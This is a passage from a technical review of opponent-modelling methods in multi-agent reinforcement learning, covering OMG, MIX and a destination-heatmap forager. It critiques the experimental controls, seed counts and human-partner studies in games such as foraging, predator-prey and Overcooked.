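4. The Q-network takes the subgoal as an extra input.

The selector has an optimistic version for cooperative games and a conservative version for games with conflicting interests. The optimistic version picks the state whose embedding $g$ gives the highest value $V(s_t, g)$, the average of the controlled agent's Q-values over its actions. The conservative version picks the state with the lowest value. If the next five states have values of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the optimistic selector takes the second and the conservative selector the fourth. The "subgoal" is therefore the best or worst upcoming state for the controlled agent, and the opponent may not be aiming for it.

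The inference network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p_\theta(s_t \mid \hat g_t, \tau_t)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q_\phi(\hat g_t \mid \tau_t, s_t)\,\|\,p_\psi(\bar g_t \mid s^g_t)\big),$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the inferred subgoal, $\bar g_t$ the selected one, and $\tau_t$ the history of states and all agents' actions. The first term rewards an embedding that helps to reconstruct the current state. Only the second term connects it to the future, and Yu and colleagues give that term a weight of 0.001 in their experiments.

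Early inferences are unreliable, so the Q-network initially trains on the selected subgoal half the time, and this share gradually falls to zero. After training, OMG still needs the history of states and opponents' actions.

Yu and colleagues ran a small test on an 11-by-11 grid, where the opponent heads for one of two rewards and the agent earns a reward only by arriving first. They gave one agent the opponent's true subgoal and another the opponent's true next action. The agent given the subgoal learned faster because there were fewer combinations of state and subgoal than of state and action. After 10 million steps, both had learned useful values. The test did not measure how well an agent can infer the subgoal.

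In the main experiments, Yu and colleagues trained each method five times with ten opponent policies. In foraging, OMG scored about the same as LIAM and a simpler action predictor but finished episodes in fewer steps. In predator-prey, where the agent was one of three predators, OMG scored higher than both. In the hardest test, the agent played StarCraft with 30 unfamiliar teammate policies. The optimistic version of OMG beat the other methods on all three maps, while the conservative version did about as well as an agent with no model. The StarCraft results are averages over 100 episodes of fine-tuning, so they may include some learning about the new teammates.

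It is less clear that OMG succeeds by looking far ahead. In foraging, a horizon of five steps worked better than one or ten, and choosing subgoals by value worked better than choosing them at random or always taking the first or third step. But with a horizon of five, the selector picked the next state 35.4% of the time and the fifth only 2.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a horizon of one is essentially another way of modelling actions.

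They also measured how often the opponent's later trajectory passed through the inferred subgoal. This hit ratio rose during training but stayed at or below about 0.16. The ratio is hard to interpret because it counts each correctly predicted state only once and divides by the length of the episode. A model that correctly predicted the same destination throughout a ten-state episode would score 0.1.

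Petran and Edelkamp object to predicting whole future states because these states include context, such as walls and free space, that limits movement but is nobody's goal. Their model predicts only the opponent's destination.

### MIX: four encoders and a gate

MIX, a method from Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, predicts several things and learns how to combine them. Its four separate recurrent encoders all read the controlled agent's current observation and previous action, but each has its own decoder and target.

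| Encoder | Training target | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The opponents' next actions | Squared error |
| Observations | The opponents' current observations | Squared error |
| Future states | All agents' observations one or two steps later | Squared error |
| Future rewards | The sum of the agent's own rewards over the next 2 to 10 steps | Contrastive |

The reward target is $R^H_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} r^1_{t+k}$. Its encoder minimises the average of

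$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(u_t \cdot v(R^H_t)/\delta\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(u_t \cdot v(R^H_j)/\delta\big)}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the decoder's output, $v$ is a learned layer that turns a reward sum into a vector, $j$ runs over the training batch, and $\delta$ is a temperature. This loss has the same form as CLAM's, but it matches an embedding with the rewards that followed it. If three of the four sums in a batch are 0, no encoder can get the loss for those three below $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and separating their embeddings doesn't help. An encoder trained with this objective can therefore ignore differences between situations that lead to the same rewards.

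The encoders share no parameters, so their losses do not compete and need no relative weights. A projection layer then converts each embedding into a vector $e^k_t$ of a common length. A gating layer reads all four vectors and gives each expert $k$ a weight for every feature:

$$[w^1, \ldots, w^4] = \text{softmax}\big(g([e^1_t, \ldots, e^4_t])\big), \qquad z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k_t.$$

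The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, and the experts' weights for each feature sum to 1. With two experts and two features, suppose the experts' vectors are (1.0, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). If the first expert has a weight of 0.75 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, the resulting embedding is (0.80, 0.67), with its first feature mostly from the first expert and its second mostly from the second expert. DRON's gate instead gives each expert a single weight for all features.

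The projections and the gate learn together with the policy, but the policy's errors do not adjust the encoders. The policy therefore affects how MIX combines the predictions, but not what each encoder learns. After training, the designer discards the decoders, and the agent acts on local information alone.

### Certainty about a bad result

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues support the reward encoder with a proposition about entropy, the measure of uncertainty. Let $G_t$ be the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, $z^r_t$ the reward encoder's embedding, and $\rho_t$ the sequence of the agent's next $H$ rewards. If rewards take discrete values, then

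$$\mathcal{H}(G_t \mid o^1_t, z^r_t) \leq \mathcal{H}(\rho_t) - I(\rho_t;\, z^r_t) + C.$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the embedding reduces uncertainty about the next $H$ rewards. $C$ covers later rewards and does not depend on the embedding.

The proof splits the return into the first $H$ rewards and the rest. The discounted sum of those first rewards cannot be more uncertain than the full sequence, and ignoring the observation $o^1_t$ cannot reduce the uncertainty. This leaves the uncertainty about the sequence given the embedding, which equals $\mathcal{H} - I$. A more informative embedding therefore lowers an upper limit on uncertainty about the return.

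The proposition does not prove that the agent will earn more, since an agent that loses every game has no uncertainty about its return. A lower limit also does not mean that the uncertainty itself has fallen. Suppose the next reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the observation already reveals which it will be. An embedding that repeats this information lowers the limit by one bit but leaves the agent's uncertainty unchanged.

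Future rewards may also be the same for opponents that the agent should treat differently. An agent that still plays rock-paper-scissors at random wins, ties and loses equally often, whether the opponent always plays rock or always plays paper. Its future rewards therefore contain no information about which opponent it faces, even though knowing this would let it win every round. The rewards start to differ between the two opponents once the agent favours a move. VariBAD avoids this problem because its reward predictions take the agent's action into account.

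In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found a related problem in single-agent learning. Under mild assumptions, two popular objectives can produce representations that lack information needed for the best policy. MIX's experiments therefore have to show whether its objective helps.

### Four games

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM (which predicts others' observations and actions), MeLIBA (which predicts actions and represents uncertainty), OMG, and an agent with no opponent model. All five learned with PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm.

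| Game | What the agent sees | Seeds, seen / unseen opponents | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Part of the state | 10 / 10 | MIX and LIAM lead | MIX and LIAM lead |
| Predator-prey | Part of the state | 5 / 10 | MIX leads | MIX is level or ahead |
| Foraging | Everything | 5 / 5 | MIX leads against the most diverse opponents, otherwise level with OMG | MIX is level or ahead, except that OMG is slightly better against the least diverse |
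| Football | Everything | 20 / – | MIX leads | – |

The predator-prey and foraging experiments used three sets of trained opponents with different amounts of diversity. The gaps between methods were generally wider with more diverse opponents. Every method did worse against unseen opponents, and those results were noisier.

The poker test was fairly easy. The six unseen opponents used new strategies, one from each of Hoehn and colleagues' regions, so the same six replies were enough to beat them. At the start of each new hand, the agent also saw its opponent's card from the previous hand, even when a fold would normally have kept it hidden.

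In football, the agent tries to score against a goalkeeper and five defenders, all controlled by the game's built-in program. MIX's lead may come from predicting what these familiar opponents will do next, or simply from having a memory. It cannot come from recognising different policies, because the opponents follow the same rules in every episode.

OMG did badly in predator-prey, and against the least diverse predators it scored below the agent with no model. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues blame its reliance on reconstructing the future global state, which is harder when the agent sees only part of the current state. They had also replaced OMG's usual inputs with local observations, so the test measures an adapted OMG outside the conditions it was designed for.

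Partial observability cannot fully explain OMG's results. OMG was also less competitive in football, where the agent sees everything but has to handle 115 observation features. And in Kuhn poker, where the opponent's card is hidden, MIX's own future-state encoder was one of the two most useful. A future state may be a good target in a small game even when part of it is hidden.

### What each part contributes

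Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether an embedding trained to predict an agent's own rewards can identify the agent's opponent. They froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier to identify the opponent from the embedding, using 1,600 episodes for training and 400 for testing. The reward embedding and the combined embedding both beat an untrained encoder of the same design in poker, predator-prey and foraging. In poker, the untrained encoder stayed near chance. The reward embedding therefore carries information about who the opponent is, but the test does not show that the policy uses it.

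The researchers also trained policies on one embedding at a time. The reward embedding was the best of the four in predator-prey and foraging but performed poorly in poker, where the embeddings of opponents' observations and future states worked best. The action embedding was generally weak but did well in football. MIX matched the best single embedding in predator-prey, beat all four in foraging and football, and fell slightly behind the observation embedding in poker. These results are the best evidence that the useful target depends on the task.

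In foraging, MIX also beat three simpler designs:

- one recurrent encoder of the same total size, trained on all four targets
- four encoders with their embeddings placed side by side
- a gate that picks only one embedding at each step

MIX's lead over the agent with no opponent model does not isolate the value of prediction, because that agent has no memory. The single encoder is an important comparison because it has a memory and the same targets as MIX. In predator-prey, it beat the agent with no opponent model when distant predators were hidden, but not when all of them were visible. MIX kept its lead in both versions. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suspect that the four losses interfere with each other in a shared encoder.

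In predator-prey, the reward encoder worked noticeably better with the contrastive loss than with squared error. Predicting the full sequence of rewards instead of their sum made little difference. Size does not seem to explain MIX's results, since it still came first in one test with larger versions of the other methods and in another with smaller MIX encoders. MIX takes 5.18 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.73 for LIAM. It trained in 4.3 hours, compared with 3.4 for LIAM and 8.5 for OMG.

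MIX still leaves some choices to the designer. The gate can only combine the four targets it is given, and the researchers tuned the reward and future-state horizons separately for each game.

MIX also needs opponents' records during training. Three of its encoders learn from the opponents' actions or observations, although none needs them after training. The reward encoder doesn't need these records because it predicts the agent's own rewards. In the predator-prey test, a policy with only this encoder did about as well as the full system, so an agent there could have managed without the records. In Kuhn poker, an agent without them would have lost the two most useful encoders.

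## Testing whether the agent model causes the gain

An agent can benefit from a model that never had to predict anything about its opponent, as MIX's reward encoder showed. The gain may even be unrelated to the opponent. The model's loss may make training more stable, its encoder may supply a memory that the comparison agent lacks, or the extra parameters may help by themselves.

### Random predictions and agents with a memory

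What an extra loss trains a network to predict can matter surprisingly little. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) trained single agents to predict random features of future observations after random sequences of actions. In Atari games and a set of 3D tasks, this worked about as well as hand-designed prediction tasks. In another test, agents whose state-representation layers were trained only on the random predictions still outperformed an ordinary actor-critic agent. Predicting an opponent's actions might therefore speed up learning even in a game where the opponent is irrelevant.

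Agents with memory can learn to represent their partners without an extra loss for doing so. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to play the cooking game Overcooked using only the reward. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. As an episode went on, a linear classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory with increasing accuracy.

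The researchers also tested agents that could see only their own grid cell and what they were carrying. With new partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A recurrent agent that had trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and an agent without memory delivered 1.08. More than half of the gap between the best and worst agents therefore came from having memory, which helps an agent keep track of the kitchen as well as its partner. Comparing an opponent model only with a memoryless agent could make the model appear responsible for the whole gap.

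Different controls test different explanations:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Recurrent agent without a model | Whether memory is enough |
| Network of equal size without the model's loss | Whether extra parameters are enough |
| Same network with an unrelated prediction target | Whether any extra loss would help |
| Untrained encoder of the same design | Whether training adds information to the embedding |
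| Agent with full access to the other agent's data | How much there is to gain |
| Prediction removed during use | Whether the trained policy relies on it |

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a recurrent agent, a full-access agent and a version that predicted only its own data. The MIX paper used an untrained encoder, a useful check because even a random recurrent network retains traces of its past inputs.

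To test whether a policy uses a prediction, researchers have to change or remove the prediction while the agent plays, because finding information in an embedding does not show that the policy uses it. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment, the classifier could partly recover partners' speeds even from the agent that had trained with one partner and never needed to tell partners apart. In the coin game, agents predicted half of their partner's moves without playing any better.

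### Foraging with a predicted destination

Petran and Edelkamp did this in their foraging game. They used two symmetrical maps, a dense one with five pieces of food near the centre and a sparse one with seven pieces spread out behind walls. The agent's view extended either two or five cells. Two equally good players would split the food evenly, averaging 2.5 pieces each on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one.

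A transformer reads the agent's current observation, up to 50 earlier ones, and the changes between successive observations, which can show, for example, that the opponent has just disappeared into the fog. It outputs a heatmap of the probability that each cell is the opponent's next destination. The Q-network receives the heatmap as an extra layer of its map-like input, so the prediction lines up with the walls and food.

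After each episode, the training labels are computed from its complete game states. Suppose the opponent eats at cell (7, 3) on step 12 and at (2, 9) on step 20, then finds nothing more. Steps 1 to 12 get the label (7, 3) and steps 13 to 20 get (2, 9). All later steps get the opponent's final position.

The program then blurs each label, giving a cell at distance $d$ from the destination a weight of

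$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this blurred label and the heatmap, so a near miss costs less than a distant one. During training, $\sigma^2$ shrinks from 2 to 0.5, which lowers the weight of an adjacent cell from 78% of the central weight to 37%.

These hindsight labels record where the opponent ended up, which may not be where it was heading. The training opponent, Greedy, walks to the nearest food it believes is there but gives up if it believes the agent is closer. If it heads for food A, gives up and then eats food B, the steps towards A also get the label B.

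The baseline was a DQN with the same Q-network and the same inputs apart from the heatmap. Petran and Edelkamp trained both agents for 30,000 episodes against Greedy, with three random seeds per setting, and then tested each trained agent for 1,000 episodes against each opponent.

The experiments also varied how the agents learned from rewards. One-step returns use the ordinary DQN target, which combines the next reward with the network's estimate of later rewards, while three-step returns include the next three rewards before the estimate. If food is six steps away, its reward needs at least six successive updates to affect the estimate at the starting position with one-step returns, but as few as two with three-step returns.

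The baseline often did poorly with one-step training. On the sparse map with short vision, one of its three runs collapsed. With long vision, all three finished with only 37–46% of an even share. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed on either map.

### Blanking the heatmap

Petran and Edelkamp then set every cell of the heatmap to zero while the trained agent played. The table shows the agent's average lead over the baseline, in pieces of food, on the sparse map before and after blanking. Simple is a forager that picks a random piece of food and pursues it until it is gone. The tracker sees the whole map, races to food near the agent and waits there to block the agent.

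| Opponent and agent's vision | Three-step | Three-step, blanked | One-step | One-step, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, short | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71* | +0.28* |
| Simple, short | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66* | +0.42* |
| Tracker, short | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52* | +0.52* |
| Greedy, long | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Simple, long | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker, long | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

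*Excludes the collapsed baseline run.

With three-step returns, blanking removed the whole lead in five of the six rows, but with one-step returns some of it always remained. Petran and Edelkamp conclude that the model both stabilises difficult training and supplies useful predictions during play.

The first benefit may be easy to get without an opponent model. Against Greedy with long vision, the baseline averaged about 1.7 with one-step returns. Adding an opponent model raised that average to 3.2, while switching to three-step returns instead raised it to about 3.1.

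The second benefit is harder to measure. The blanked agent fell 0.47 below the baseline, whereas losing useful information alone might only have returned it to the baseline's level. This may be partly because the agent had learned to rely on the heatmap instead of other clues. Another reason is that the Q-network had never received a blank heatmap in training, since the probabilities in a real one add up to 1. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that blanking corrupts the input as well as removing information.

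Grover and colleagues had found signs of the same problem in their wrestling experiment. Replacing an opponent's embedding with zeros hurt performance more than replacing it with a different opponent's embedding, and they attributed this to the zeros being unlike anything in training. A heatmap from another game would be a fairer replacement than a blank one. To test the effect on training, researchers could train an agent from the start with heatmaps from the wrong games. If training was just as stable, the stability would have little to do with predicting the opponent.

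### Vision, food and an opponent that follows the agent

The three-step agent depended more on the heatmap when it could see less. Against Greedy on the sparse map, blanking the heatmap reduced its food count by 1.10 pieces with short vision and 0.48 with long vision. In one-step training, however, the opponent-model agent's lead over the baseline grew with longer vision, because the agent improved and the baseline got worse.

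On the dense map, there was usually more food nearby, so losing a race mattered less. The opponent model added at most 0.23 wherever the baseline trained successfully. Its largest lead on this map was 0.57, against Greedy, with short vision and one-step returns. Blanking reduced that lead only to 0.53, so almost all of it came from better training.

The tracker is a test case in which the opponent's target depends on the agent itself. A forager's destination depends on the map, which fog can hide. But the agent already knows its own position, so it should gain little from predicting where the tracker is going. The three-step results fit this, with leads of only 0.12 and 0.02.

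Yet with short vision, blanking still made the agent do about 0.4 worse against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp suggest that the heatmap showed the tracker approaching through the fog. The unfamiliar input could also have caused the drop, and if so, it might have caused a similar share of the larger drop against Greedy.

### What the baseline lacked

The heatmap summarises up to 50 past observations that the baseline never receives, so Petran and Edelkamp cannot tell whether the stability comes from predicting destinations or from having a structured summary of the past. A recurrent DQN would test whether memory alone helps, and training the same transformer on an unrelated target would test whether the prediction matters. The transformer had also trained in advance on games between Greedy and Simple agents, so it had already learned from Simple's behaviour when the policy first encountered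 Simple.

A simpler memory provided much of the model's benefit. When both agents received a map of estimated food and opponent positions, the average lead against Greedy on the sparse map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with long vision, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with short vision. The lead that remained with short vision is some of the study's best evidence that predicting a destination helps when the opponent is often out of sight, although a baseline with a full memory might reduce that lead further.

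Three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. The lead of 0.64 over Greedy had a standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 1.14 if the results are normally distributed. The interval for the lead of 0.31 over Simple is about −0.46 to 1.08. The 1,000 test episodes per seed do not narrow these intervals much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

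Leaving out the collapsed run reduces the reported lead, since the baseline did very badly in that run. It also leaves only two pairs of runs in that setting. Petran and Edelkamp report the collapse separately as evidence of instability.

The results of Du and Kiekintveld's network defender varied somewhat more between runs when it had no opponent model, which is limited evidence that opponent models stabilise training.

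### What a small pool of opponents can establish

Scripted opponents are useful for finding causes because the experimenter knows their goals and can change one thing at a time, as with the tracker. They are much less useful for estimating how well a method will work against opponents in general.

Suppose two methods are equally good overall, and each is equally likely to do better against any given opponent. In a test with three opponents, one of the methods will do better than the other against all three a quarter of the time, however many games they play. With ten opponents, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Even ten may be too few if they all come from the same training algorithm and behave similarly.

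Nobody appears to have repeated Petran and Edelkamp's experiment, but *JaxAHT* independently tested LIAM and MeLIBA. It gave each method the same computing budget and tuned each separately. The new teammates included scripted agents, trained agents and, in foraging and Overcooked, policies based on human play. No method was consistently best, and modelling teammates helped mainly in scenarios where they had distinct roles.

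The benchmark divides each score by the best known score with that teammate, so that a weak teammate does not make the agent look bad. The researchers found that estimating the best possible score by training an agent from scratch with one teammate often gives too low a number. If the true maximum is 10 but the estimate is 8, an agent that scores 5 appears to achieve 63% of the maximum instead of 50%.

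Using only a few seeds is also becoming harder to justify in simple games. The *JaxAHT* software trained 300 copies of LIAM in a small foraging game in about two hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the older software would have taken 202 hours.

The choice of game also matters. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) examined why agents that train with copies of themselves often fail with new partners in Overcooked. They collected positions from games between independently trained agents, then started training episodes from those positions. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, but on one map their average score with other agents rose from 59 to 140.

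Many of the failures had therefore come from unfamiliar positions and could be fixed without better predictions of the partner. A method that trains with many partners may seem to model them well only because its training covered more positions. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game with limited vision and hidden recipes, so that agents must interpret each other's behaviour. Training on a wider range of positions was not enough in this version, and all the methods they tested struggled with many of the maps.

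### Human partners

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, tested an agent called TALENTS with 119 people in a harder version of Overcooked. TALENTS groups recorded play into strategies and gives more weight to those that predict its partner's actions well. It always returns a little weight to every strategy so it can detect when its partner switches.

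Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents. However, the three agents had trained differently, and Li and colleagues did not pair people with a version of TALENTS that lacked its partner model. With simulated partners, TALENTS had the best overall average, but on a map with a rigid division of labour it scored 28, while an agent that had simply trained with a varied population scored 70.

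In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison by testing a language-model agent with and without a module that infers what its partner intends. With a fixed scripted teammate, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, with ten games per version, although Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive.

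With 68 human participants, the module made no significant difference to the team's score. The researchers compared each person's best scores with and without the module. Depending on who could send messages, the average score was between 7 points lower and 4 points higher with the module. Participants felt, however, that the agent with the module understood them better.

Participants said they watched the agent's actions and adjusted their own, which may have made up for the missing module. A scripted teammate cannot adjust like this, so tests with scripted teammates may overstate how much an agent model helps a team that includes a person.
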